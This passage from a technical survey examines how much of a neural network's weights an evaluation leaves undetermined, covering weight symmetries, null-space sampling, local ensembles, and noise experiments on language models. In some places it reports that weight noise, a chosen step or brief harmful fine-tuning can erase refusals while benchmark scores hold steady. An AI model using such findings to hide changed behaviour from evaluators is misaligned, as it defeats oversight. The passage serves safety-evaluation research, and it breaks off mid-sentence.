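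Tran and colleagues also prove that a single attention layer with rotary encoding has no other redundancy, apart from the order of its heads. The proof requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads score positions the same way. They know of no complete list of redundancies for whole models, but they mention one that spans all the layers of models such as Llama. These models pass a list of numbers from layer to layer, and we can rotate the whole list without changing the output if we adjust every matrix that reads or writes it.

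Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 28,672 neurons and 64 heads. The heads form eight groups, and the heads in a group share their key and value matrices, so the count for attention goes by groups. The model passes 8,192 numbers from layer to layer. Its known redundant directions are:

| Change that leaves the function the same | Redundant directions |
|---|---|
| Query and key matrices (8 × 128 per layer) | 0.08 million |
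| Value and output matrices (8 × 128² per layer) | 10.5 million |
| Rescaling each neuron | 2.3 million |
| Rescaling the inputs to each block | 1.3 million |
| Rotating the numbers passed between layers | 33.6 million |
| Adding the same amount to every token's score | 0.008 million |
| Total | 47.7 million |

The total is about 0.07 percent of 70 billion weights, which is a minimum because it leaves out dead neurons and any undiscovered redundancy. Morrow calculates 131,072 redundant directions per layer for the query and key matrices of the similar Llama 2 70B, but that calculation omits the rotary restriction, which reduces the number to 1,024.

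In small models, the share of redundant directions can reach about one percent. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) count over 1.1 million of them in a transformer with 110 million weights. They also tested weight changes on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The changes their theory permits left the outputs the same to machine precision, while others caused large errors.

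Weights can drift along redundant directions during training. Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare and found that plain gradient descent hardly moved the query and key weights along these directions, but AdamW, a common training method, did move them. Resetting those weights every 200 steps to an equivalent, balanced choice made no difference to the overall loss. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the freedom between value and output matrices to find weights that are easier to compress. It does not adjust the query and key matrices because rotary encoding allows them too few free rotations to help.

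### Functional dimension and decisive sets

Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension as the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can produce at the network's current weights. The rank on one particular set is the batch functional dimension. The number of open directions is the functional dimension minus the batch functional dimension.

(For ReLU networks, the definitions exclude inputs at which a neuron is exactly on the point of switching, because the Jacobian may not exist there.)

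Our two-neuron network has six weights and two rescaling directions, so its functional dimension is 4. The inputs 0, 1, 5 and 6 have rank 4 and leave no other direction undetermined. A million inputs between 0 and 3 have only rank 2, because the second neuron outputs zero on all of them. They leave two more directions undetermined, one that moves the bend at x = 4 and one that changes the slope beyond it.

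For any network whose outputs vary smoothly with its weights, some finite test set leaves no direction open. If a direction is still open, the output on some untested input changes along it, and adding that input to the test set raises the rank by at least one. The rank can't exceed the number of weights, so after finitely many additions no open directions remain. For ReLU networks, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient number of inputs is at most the functional dimension and at least that dimension divided by the number of outputs.

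Grigsby and colleagues call a set of inputs decisive, roughly, when it covers a large enough part of the input space. In a later paper, *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) restate the main result that any decisive set reaches the full functional dimension, provided the weights are generic and a small change to them does not rearrange the network's linear pieces. A linear piece is a region of input space on which a ReLU network's output is a linear function of the input. If the input is a single number, two test points inside a piece determine its line. If the input has d coordinates, d + 1 points in general position determine the linear function. Testing that many points in every piece therefore determines the function for all nearby weights.

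Covering every piece is rarely practical, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of weights (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025, *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*). But the pieces share weights, so they can't vary independently, and a much smaller, well-chosen set can be enough.

So within a fixed architecture, a finite test can determine all nearby behavior if the testers choose the right inputs and record enough about each one. The right inputs depend on the network. If the second neuron switched on at x = 7 instead of x = 4, the inputs 0, 1, 5 and 6 would have rank 2, and none of them would activate that neuron. If we allow wider networks, no finite set of inputs is enough. For example, adding a third neuron, 2·ReLU(x − 10), would leave the four recorded outputs at 3, 9, 38 and 49 but change the output for every x above 10.

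### Measurements on real and random inputs

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 6,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST to see how many directions ordinary data fix. The networks had 784 inputs, one per pixel, three hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs. With 30 neurons per hidden layer, a network has 25,720 weights and 90 rescaling directions, so its functional dimension is at most 25,630.

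On 20,000 images of random noise, the rank fell from 25,630 early in training to 24,769 at the end. Even this drop of 861 was unusual, since most of the trained networks stayed at or very near the maximum rank on noise.

On the digits, the rank was lower and fell steadily during training. This is probably partly because many pixels near the edge are black in almost every image. If a pixel is always zero, the weights attached to it never affect an output. Too few records can't be the cause, since 6,000 images with ten outputs each give 60,000 numbers, more than twice the number of weights.

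In networks with up to 21,185 weights, a separate set of 20,000 digits gave nearly the same rank as the 6,000 training images, and both ranks fell short of the maximum. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues conclude that, for these networks, testers would need images of another kind to fix the remaining directions. In larger networks, the 20,000 digits fixed more directions than the 6,000, but both ranks fell further below the maximum as the networks grew. Training on noisy digits raised the rank on the training images, bringing it close to the maximum when the noise was about as strong as the image itself.

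They also prove that enough random inputs will almost surely reach the maximum if their source can produce inputs in every region of the input space. Let m be the smallest number of inputs that could suffice. The same neurons are active throughout each region, and q is the probability that a random input lands in the least likely one. Once the number of inputs n is at least 2m/q, the chance of falling short is at most 4/(nq). For the network with 30 neurons per layer, m is at least 2,563 when the functional dimension is at its maximum. If q were one in a million, the guarantee would require about 5 billion inputs. In practice, 20,000 or 40,000 noise images were usually enough, so the bound can be much higher than necessary. The guarantee doesn't apply to a source that produces only digits.

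### When outputs determine the weights

Several identifiability theorems give conditions under which a ReLU network's outputs determine its weights up to swaps and rescalings. In our example, the graph of f is flat at zero on the left, and its slope increases by 6 at x = −0.5 and by 5 at x = 4. So one neuron switches on at −0.5, and its input weight times its outgoing weight is 6. The original input weight, bias and outgoing weight (2, 1 and 3) satisfy this, but so do 4, 2 and 1.5. We can't recover the scale of a neuron or the order of the two neurons, because neither affects the function.

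Grigsby and colleagues summarize the main results for deeper networks. Rolnick and Kording showed that this kind of reconstruction is possible for most weight settings in networks of depth two, using the geometry of the linear pieces. Phuong and Lampert showed that every architecture whose layers never get wider has at least one weight setting that we can recover in this way. For networks that use the smooth activation tanh instead of ReLU, older theorems show that the function a network computes determines its architecture and weights, up to swaps of neurons and changes of sign.

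These theorems assume that we know the network's output for every input. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that needs only a finite set of inputs. If the rank on that set equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, then, under mild conditions, all nearby weights with the same outputs on the set are rescalings of the current ones. The noise images usually met the rank condition, but the digits did not.

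These results don't show that an ordinary benchmark determines a language model's behavior. People choose benchmark questions to measure a skill, without trying to place inputs on both sides of every bend. The theorems also require exact numerical outputs, while many benchmarks record only pass or fail, for which the rank is zero. Phuong and Lampert's result guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Even knowing a network's output on every input may not determine its weights up to swaps and rescalings, because Grigsby and colleagues construct ReLU networks that compute the same function but can't be turned into each other by those changes. This ambiguity is harmless for safety, but it shows that recovering weights is harder than one would expect from counting symmetries.

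Language models also differ from the networks in these theorems. Many use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so their outputs have no sharp bends to locate. The theorem by Tran and colleagues covers attention, but it assumes that the layer can receive any list of numbers. Someone testing Llama 3 70B with text can supply only about 128,000 different lists at each position of the first layer, one per token.

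In principle, testers could still compute the Jacobian's rank to measure how much a benchmark fixes. For Llama 3 70B, the Jacobian for a set large enough to fix every non-redundant direction would have about 70 billion columns and nearly as many independent rows, making it about as large as the full Hessian.

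## Do the weight changes an evaluation misses alter outputs on other inputs?

Known redundancies cover only about 0.07 percent of the weight directions in Llama 3 70B, so they can't account for most of the directions that an evaluation misses. The rest may well change outputs on other inputs, but the change could be as small as a billionth or large enough to reverse the output, and experiments on its size seem to conflict. Most of these experiments hold outputs constant on the training data rather than on an evaluation set, but the same mathematics applies to any finite set of inputs.

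### Large steps that changed no labels

In the spiral experiment described earlier, Maddox and colleagues found that a step of about 10 along a small classifier's 500 flattest directions changed no labels, while a step of 0.1 along the three sharpest moved the boundary between the classes. The inputs were points in a plane, so the researchers could plot the classifier's outputs over a whole region as well as at the training points.

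They repeated the test with a network of about 62,000 weights, trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This time they moved the weights along random combinations of all directions except the 200 sharpest. Even as the steps grew, the network gave more than 99 percent of the images the same labels as before, in the training set and in a separate test set.

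From this, Maddox and colleagues conclude that flat directions don't contain different models and that we could ignore them when compressing a network. They add that flat regions of the loss may still contain good models that behave differently. They claim that in a large subspace, the loss is constant and the models are alike.

Their proof covers less than their experiments do. The linear theorem described earlier applies only to predictions on the training data, and the polynomial's trade between b and c shows why the theorem can't extend to other inputs.

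### A score for each untested input

In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) derive a score for how much the output on a new input could vary among networks that are close to the trained one and fit the training data about equally well. These networks form a hypothetical collection, the local ensemble, which doesn't have to be built to compute the score.

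Let g be the gradient of the output on the new input, which is the row that the input would add to the Jacobian. A small weight change δ alters the output by g·δ, the sum of the products of their entries. Now suppose δ is random but has no component in the sharp directions. We can split g into a sharp part and a flat part, and only the flat part contributes to g·δ. If δ has the same variance v in every flat direction, the variance of the output is v times the squared length of the flat part. Its standard deviation is therefore proportional to:

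score = length of the part of g that lies in the flat directions

For the polynomial tested at 0 and 1, we can use the two unseen directions as the flat ones. The gradient at x is (1, 1, x, x²). It has no component along the trade between a₁ and a₂, because its first two entries are equal. Its component along the trade between b and c has length |x − x²|/√2, which gives these scores:

| Input x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
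|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 63.6 |

The score is zero at the tested inputs and never exceeds 0.18 between them, but it grows without limit outside that range.

A neural network has too many flat directions to list, so Madras and colleagues find the m sharpest directions with the Lanczos method and subtract g's components along them, which leaves the flat part. If m is too small, the remainder includes directions that the data determine and the score is too high, while an m that is too large removes some flat directions, so the score can miss real variation. Memory is the main constraint, because each sharp direction has one number per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, storing 300 directions would take 21 trillion numbers.

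To check the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on the same data, changing only the random seed. For each test input, they compared the average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 on a wine-quality dataset, 0.76 on the Boston and Abalone datasets, and 0.50 on the Diabetes dataset, where the predictions varied about ten times as much as on the others. The score is calculated near one set of weights, but it partly predicts which inputs separately trained networks will disagree on, even though those networks started from different random weights and may have ended up far apart. The correlation doesn't measure how much any output can change.

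In a simpler test, the training data were noisy values of sin 4x, with x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. The 20 trained networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, and less in the gap between 0 and 1. The polynomial's scores follow the same pattern. The AUC measures how well the scores identify unfamiliar inputs. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For one of these networks, removing only the two sharpest directions gave an AUC above 0.9.

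### Sampling from the null space

Miani and colleagues draw random weight changes from the null space instead of calculating a score. They start with a random step that is equally likely to point in any direction, remove the part that changes the training outputs, and add the rest to the trained weights. For a linear model that fits noise-free data exactly, Bayes' rule gives the same distribution if the prior is centered on the trained weights and equally uncertain in every direction.

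Removing the unwanted part takes one formula. If J is the Jacobian for the training data and δ is the random step, the part in the null space is:

δ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jδ

Inverting JJᵀ is the difficult step because the matrix has a row and a column for every output on every training input. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, it has 250 billion entries.

Miani and colleagues avoid this with alternating projections, a method that von Neumann published in 1949. They split the data into small batches and remove the part of the step that changes the first batch's outputs, then do the same for each remaining batch. Each removal can partly undo the earlier ones, so they go through the batches many times. With 16 images per batch and ten classes, each table to invert is only 160 by 160.

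We can apply this to the polynomial, with x = 0 and x = 1 as two batches. Raising b by 1 changes f(1) by 1 and leaves f(0) unchanged. Removing the part of this step that changes f(1) gives (−0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25), which lowers f(0) by 0.5. Removing the part that changes f(0) then gives (0, 0, 0.75, −0.25), which changes f(1) by 0.5 instead of 1. Each further round halves the remaining change in f(1), and the step approaches (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), which raises b and lowers c by the same amount and so changes neither output.

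The method converges more slowly when different batches have similar rows in the Jacobian, and if it is stopped early, the sampled weight changes still slightly alter the training outputs. Sampling takes about as long as training the network for the same number of passes through the data. Miani and colleagues used 1,000 rounds for small image datasets and 15 for their largest network.

Under this sampling, the variance of an output is proportional to the squared length of the part of its gradient that lies in the null space. That length is the local-ensemble score, computed with the exact null space instead of the flat directions. The variance is zero only when the gradient is a linear combination of the training Jacobian's rows, so the output must vary on any input that raises the Jacobian's rank. Miani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which new inputs raise the rank with high probability.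 The rank condition applies to the linear approximation and doesn't determine how large the variation is. In the polynomial, adding x = 1.01 raises the rank, but the score there is only 0.007.

Roy and colleagues prove a similar result for the network itself. Weights that produce the same training outputs form a curved surface. Their random walk takes a small step in the null space, recomputes the null space and repeats. In the limit of very small steps, the training outputs never change. The output on a new input varies during the walk if some path along the surface changes it. The proof that this surface is smooth requires the Jacobian to have full rank.

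### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Null-space sampling left accuracy on ordinary test images unchanged to three decimal places on four small image collections, including the MNIST digits (0.977) and CIFAR-10 (0.894). But Miani and colleagues averaged 30 samples, which can cancel opposite changes, and computed the outputs with the linear approximation. Their results therefore don't show that the actual network would stay as accurate with any one set of changed weights.

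This difference can be large. In a separate experiment, Roy and colleagues sampled weights from a Gaussian distribution around the trained ones. With these weights, the linear approximation classified 93 percent of handwritten digits correctly, but the actual network classified only 15 percent correctly. The samples also varied along directions fixed by the training data, so the experiment does not test the null space alone. Roy and colleagues attribute the errors to straight steps in unseen directions, which preserve the training outputs only in the linear approximation. Consistent with this, accuracy fell less when they added training data, which shrank the null space.

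Miani and colleagues tested whether the variance of a network's class scores could flag unfamiliar images. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the variance separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for a signal based on the network's highest class probability. For a network trained on house numbers, both signals separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUC of 0.96.

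Miani and colleagues ran a harder test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed every picture labeled as showing baldness, eyeglasses or a mustache, trained a network of 3.9 million weights on the rest, and tried to detect the removed types. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Unfamiliar images | Null-space sampling | Local ensembles | Ten retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
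| Bald only | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Eyeglasses only | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mustache only | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Food | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The clearest advantage over retraining is for bald faces, but local ensembles do nearly as well there, and the 0.02 difference is within the variation between runs. The ensemble of ten networks took too much compute to repeat, so its results have no error estimates. Still, the table shows that the weights near a single trained network give about as much warning of unfamiliar inputs as ten separate training runs.

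Another way to save memory is to compress the sharp directions. The squared score equals the squared length of the whole gradient minus the squared length of its sharp part. A suitable random compression, called a sketch, roughly preserves these lengths, so software can estimate the score without keeping the full directions. With 1,000 directions compressed to a million numbers each, this method reached 0.80 on bald faces.

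Miani and colleagues used a looser version of null-space sampling on a network with 28 million weights, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. To first order, this version preserves only the loss on each training image rather than all 1,000 outputs. It takes less computation but lets the weights change in more directions. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so probability can shift among the wrong classes. The AUC for detecting photographs from another collection rose only from 0.751 to 0.756, while accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, the looser version lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 85.5 percent and average confidence from 95 to 70 percent.

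### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of inputs. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same source as the training images, and the points in the spiral experiment lie in the same small region of the plane. For such inputs, the gradient may be close to a combination of the training rows, like the polynomial's gradient at x = 0.5. The detection experiments compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they can succeed only if the outputs vary by different amounts on the two.

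The experiments also use different sets of directions. With 1,000 training points and one output each, the spiral classifier has at least 1,181 unseen directions, so the 500 flattest cover less than half of them. The CIFAR-10 experiment may have few or no unseen directions. Its 50,000 images provide up to 450,000 independent numbers for 62,000 weights, so the counting limit doesn't guarantee a null space. The experiment shows that steps along flat directions rarely change labels, but it doesn't establish what steps along unseen directions do.

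Mixing many directions at random also weakens the effect on any one output. A small random step of length s in d flat directions typically changes the output by s × score/√d. A step of the same length chosen to change that output as much as possible changes it by s × score, which is 22 times as much for 500 directions and about 250 times as much for 61,800. The samplers partly avoid this weakening because they give every direction the same variance, so their steps get longer as the number of directions grows. In a null space of 3.9 million dimensions, a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each direction gives a step of length 20.

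Finally, Maddox and colleagues mostly compare labels, while the detection methods measure output values. If a classifier's probability for the correct label drops from 0.999 to 0.9, the predicted label stays the same, but the total probability of the wrong labels rises a hundredfold. An AUC, by contrast, can be close to 1 even if every change is tiny, as long as the changes are larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

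These findings are compatible. Random movement along flat directions usually changes few of a network's labels on familiar inputs. It can change the network's outputs more on unfamiliar inputs, and a deliberately chosen step can change them more still. A safety test has to cover unfamiliar inputs and may have to account for someone choosing the step, so the stability that Maddox and colleagues found gives such a test only limited support.

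### The largest change a test can miss

We can ask directly for the worst case. Let E be the evaluation set, D a set of other inputs that we care about, and δ a change to the weights. Suppose the testers would overlook a change of total size τ in their records, and we consider only steps of length r or less. With ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers, the problem is:

maximize ‖J_D δ‖ subject to ‖J_E δ‖ ≤ τ and ‖δ‖ ≤ r

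When τ is zero, δ must lie in the null space, so if D is a single output, the answer is r times its exact null-space score. For the polynomial tested at 0 and 1, a step of length 1 can change f(2) by at most 1.41.

The exact version can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the testers use x = 0, 0.01 and 0.02. These inputs fix three directions and the fourth is redundant, so no direction is open and the exact version gives zero. But raising b by 0.045 and c by 0.089 raises f(2) by about 0.45 while changing each recorded output by less than 0.001. Testers who ignore differences below 0.01 would miss this change.

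For a nonzero tolerance, we can combine the two limits into one and solve a generalized eigenvalue problem, where I is the identity matrix:

J_Dᵀ J_D δ = μ (J_Eᵀ J_E/τ² + I/r²) δ

This eigenvalue problem compares the change in the outputs on D with the sum (‖J_E δ‖/τ)² + (‖δ‖/r)², where an ordinary one would use only the length of the step. The largest μ is the greatest squared change on D that a step with a sum of 1 can produce. Every such step satisfies both of the original limits, and any step that satisfies both has a sum of at most 2. The true maximum change on D is therefore at least √μ and at most √(2μ), which is about 41 percent larger than √μ.

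The other eigenvalues let us count open directions in a way that accounts for the size of their effects. If η is the smallest change on D that matters, we count the eigenvalues μ greater than η². This count is the largest number of independent directions we can choose so that every combination of them, scaled to cost 1, changes the outputs on D by more than η. It excludes directions with tiny effects but includes those that change the outputs slightly on the records and a great deal on D.

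The method relies on a linear approximation, so it is reliable only for small weight changes. Roy and colleagues use the same quadratic expression for the squared change in a network's training outputs, and its error shrinks with the cube of the step size. For a large step, we would need to recompute the Jacobians along the way. The limit r also depends on the units of the weights, as effective dimensionality does. Finally, we have to choose D ourselves, so the result doesn't cover dangerous inputs that nobody thought to include.

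### Open directions in large models

None of these studies measures what share of the weight directions an evaluation misses would change a large model's outputs on other inputs. Miani and colleagues measured how much the outputs of their largest network, the ImageNet one, varied, but not how many directions changed them. The rank measurements by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do provide a count for small ReLU networks.

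Sampling unseen directions at random would not reveal what share of the independent ones are open, because if even one is open, a random unseen direction almost certainly is too. In the polynomial example, one of the two independent unseen directions is open, but nearly every mix of the two changes f(2). Random sampling works better for estimating the average size of the change in outputs on a chosen set of inputs.

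For a modest evaluation, such measurements may be possible even on a model with 70 billion weights. If testers record one probability for each of 10,000 questions, JJᵀ has only 100 million entries. Software can compute these without storing the Jacobian. This takes roughly 100 million derivative calculations on single questions, which should be much less work than training the model. Numerical precision may be the harder problem, because similar questions produce nearly dependent rows, and inverting JJᵀ then magnifies the rounding errors.

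## What do small weight changes do to a language model's other abilities?

Miani and colleagues sampled null spaces only in image classifiers. The closest evidence for language models comes from researchers who removed flat directions from the weights, added random noise to them, or searched for the most damaging step of a given length, and then scored the model on several tasks.

### Flat on average, steep for a few inputs

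A direction in weight space can look flat on average because moving the weights along it barely changes the loss on any input, or because it changes the loss a lot on only a few. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 500 along one direction for one input in 10,000, and zero for the rest. The average curvature is 0.05. A second direction with a curvature of 1 on every input looks 20 times as sharp on average, but on that one input the first direction's curvature is 500 times the second's.

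Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this effect to separate memorized text from general skills in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. A small weight change can easily stop a model from reciting a memorized passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply. Different passages depend on different directions in weight space, so averaging over many texts dilutes each passage's curvature. Directions that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature in the average.

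The researchers measured this average with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher information matrix one weight matrix at a time. A weight matrix multiplies a list of incoming numbers a, and software can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each number that comes out. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then gᵢaⱼ. For two weights, the exact Fisher entry is the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ over the data. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

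(average of gᵢgₖ) × (average of aⱼaₗ)

K-FAC's approximation, built from two smaller tables, equals the exact curvature table if the matrix's inputs and the gradients vary independently. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the exact table has 10¹² entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. Each K-FAC direction combines one eigenvector from each small table, and its curvature is the product of their eigenvalues.

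K-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices, and Granziol and Juarev's comparison showed that these interactions can be large. The method can still rank directions within one matrix, which is how Merullo and colleagues used it.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of three of the model's 32 layers. In each matrix, they kept the directions with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 percent of the matrix's total, and set the components along all other directions to zero. This changes the weights more than the small steps the Jacobian describes, but it removes only directions that look unimportant on average.

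The table gives the model's scores in percent. For the first row, the model received 64 tokens from its training data and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Completing famous quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Word problems in arithmetic (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Mathematics exam questions | 23.4 | 15.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
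| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Computer science exam questions | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

Performance fell most on memorized text, followed by arithmetic and facts recalled from memory. Logical reasoning stayed mostly intact. The rise on true/false expressions may be partly chance, because a few hundred questions are too few to measure a five-point difference precisely.

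On one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning steps but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on who runs a given company dropped by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on a country's largest city barely changed.

An average can hide large drops on individual tasks. The mean score on a collection of 27 reasoning tasks fell only from 49.9 to 47.5, but two of those tasks fell much further: multi-step arithmetic from 29.2 to 11.6, and counting objects from 62.4 to 39.6.

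The removed directions were not perfectly flat when taken together, because removing them raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts text less well. Suppressing memorized text also doesn't require measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues got similar suppression, at a slightly lower perplexity, by dropping the components of the weight matrices with the smallest singular values, without using any data.

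Researchers have offered two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorized many small sums, or exact calculation may need precise directions that few other tasks use. The benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Random noise

Other researchers add Gaussian noise, changing each weight by an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The resulting step has a length of about σ times the square root of the number of weights, which is about 84 for σ = 0.001 and 7 billion weights.

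Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested models with noise added to their weights on general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B kept a refusal score of 100 percent up to σ = 0.001. Its scores stayed at 76 percent for general knowledge and 84 percent for mathematics up to σ = 0.0015. Its coding score rose from 88 to 89 percent, then fell to 74 percent at σ = 0.004, 45 percent at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

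Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. Larger models have wider basins, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, hardly has one. The width also depends on the ability. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, the basin was narrower for coding than for general knowledge. In a Mistral model, it was much narrower for refusals, so noise could weaken refusals without changing the score on a general-knowledge test.

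The exact widths of the basins are uncertain. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the raw scores support a width of 0.001, while a statistical test in the same paper gives 0.01. Even inside the basin, where scores are stable, the wording of an answer often changed while the final answer stayed correct.

### Different noise, different strengths

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for noise that improves a model. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, mostly at σ = 0.001, and defined the solution density as the chance that random noise ε raises a model's score s by at least a margin m:

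δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

θ stands for the original weights. When the margin m is 0, the density is the share of noisy models that do at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, this share rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. The density also grew with model size for larger margins, such as 5 percent.

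Next, they compared 500 noisy versions of each model on seven tasks: four in mathematics, and one each in programming, ordering the sentences of a story, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the versions from worst to best on each task. The spectral discordance is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks. It is 0 if all seven rankings agree, 1 if they are unrelated on average, and as high as 7/6 if they tend to oppose one another.

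Discordance also rose with model size. In the larger models, a version's rank on one task was a weaker predictor of its rank on another, and many versions ranked near the top on some tasks and near the bottom on others. Gan and Isola describe these versions as specialists that improve on one task and get worse on others. A discordance close to 1 supports the weaker claim that strength on one task doesn't predict strength on another, since a systematic trade-off would push discordance above 1.

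### How much of this is real

Sampling noise could produce part of both trends. Gan and Isola sampled each token from the model's probabilities, so even an unchanged model would get a slightly different score each time. If the weight noise had no effect, about half of the noisy models would match or beat the original, and the seven rankings would be unrelated. In a small model, the same weight noise damages performance on every task, which lowers the density and makes the rankings agree. The wider basins that Chen and colleagues found in larger models would therefore raise both measures even without specialists.

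Chance can't explain all of the gains, because some carry over to new questions. Gan and Isola picked the best noisy models on 200 training questions, and even the single best one clearly beat the original on separate test questions. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeatedly splits the highest-scoring weight changes into two random halves and compares the main directions in each. In every case, the halves agreed more than they would by chance. They usually shared a small set of directions rather than a single average direction.

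But a real gain in score may not reflect a gain in ability. Gan and Isola made 3,000 noisy versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and had the best 50 vote on each GSM8K answer, which gave 86.7 percent accuracy. On 19.0 percent of the questions, the original model had already found the right number but written it in a format that the marking software rejected. The vote solved another 12.3 percent that the original had got wrong, and missed 0.7 percent that the original had got right. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement.

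Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains from voting and then got most of them without changing the weights. They added a random bias to each token's score and kept it the same for every question and every position in the answer. As before, they tested many such sets of biases on a small set of questions, kept the best, and combined the resulting answers by vote. On competition mathematics, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the same procedure with noisy weights. With 5,000 candidates for each method, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

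The chemistry test shows that a higher score can be misleading. The random biases scored 42.7 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for the noisy weights and 28.6 percent for the original model. They beat the noisy weights by predicting the most common reaction type more often. When each type counted equally, the random biases scored 26.7 percent and the noisy weights scored 29.7 percent.

Gains from voting are weak evidence that specialists exist near the original weights. Dufour and colleagues show that varied outputs, selection and voting can produce similar gains with the weights frozen, though their results do not rule out such specialists.

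### Why some models have more experts

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 models with a stricter test. For GSM8K, they drew 300 noisy versions at each of several noise levels. They scored these versions on 32 questions, then tested the best 20 on 64 new ones. They counted a version as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 percentage points on the new questions (at least seven more correct answers).

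The search found GSM8K experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20 percent of the rescored versions were experts, but the share was 87 percent for two models and at most 3 percent for ten. The share didn't always grow with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was 87 percent at 3 billion weights and 25 percent at 7 billion. This doesn't contradict the trend in solution density, because a model that already solves most of the problems has little room for a 10-point gain.

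Gröger and colleagues explain the differences by the size of a target region in the model's internal states. They train a shift adapter, which adds one learned list of numbers after each layer, the same for every input. This shift can make a model answer in French, for example, or copy its input. They then rescale the shift and rotate it away from its trained direction, over a grid of 7 magnitudes and 9 angles. They measure the region's size as the share of the grid where the model keeps at least half of the trained gain. On this account, random noise creates an expert when it pushes the model's internal state into the region, which is more likely if the region is large.

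The search covered nine behaviors in all 18 models, or 162 combinations, and found an expert in only 12. It found none in the quarter of combinations with the smallest regions, and the share rose to 3, 10 and 17 percent in the next three quarters as the regions got larger. French, pirate talk and playing a grumpy critic had the narrowest regions and no experts in any model.

The pattern fits the explanation but rests on only 12 successes. Larger regions also correlated with stronger trained behavior, so region size may partly measure how easily a model can learn the behavior. The researchers measured the regions for these nine behaviors, not for GSM8K, where they found most of the experts.

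### The most damaging direction

Chen and colleagues also searched for the direction of weight change that does the most harm, using steps as long as the random ones. On all three of their main models, knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals collapsed at the smallest step they tried, although the models tolerated much larger random steps.

The earlier comparison of random and chosen steps makes this less surprising. With 7 billion directions available, a step aimed at one output changes that output about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step of the same size, in the linear approximation. So a model can be stable under nearly all random noise and still have directions in which a tiny step ruins it.

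Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues measured the overall weight change from three kinds of fine-tuning, then moved the weights along each direction using the same step lengths. A developer's own update, trained on data similar to the original, behaved much like random noise. Training on a different set of instructions narrowed the basin. Along the direction produced by a short run on harmful examples, refusals collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

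The basin does give a mathematical guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst, but only over a very short distance. It applies to a model that gets fresh random noise in its weights each time someone uses it. If p is the average refusal score with noise of size σ, then after any weight change of length r the average score is at least:

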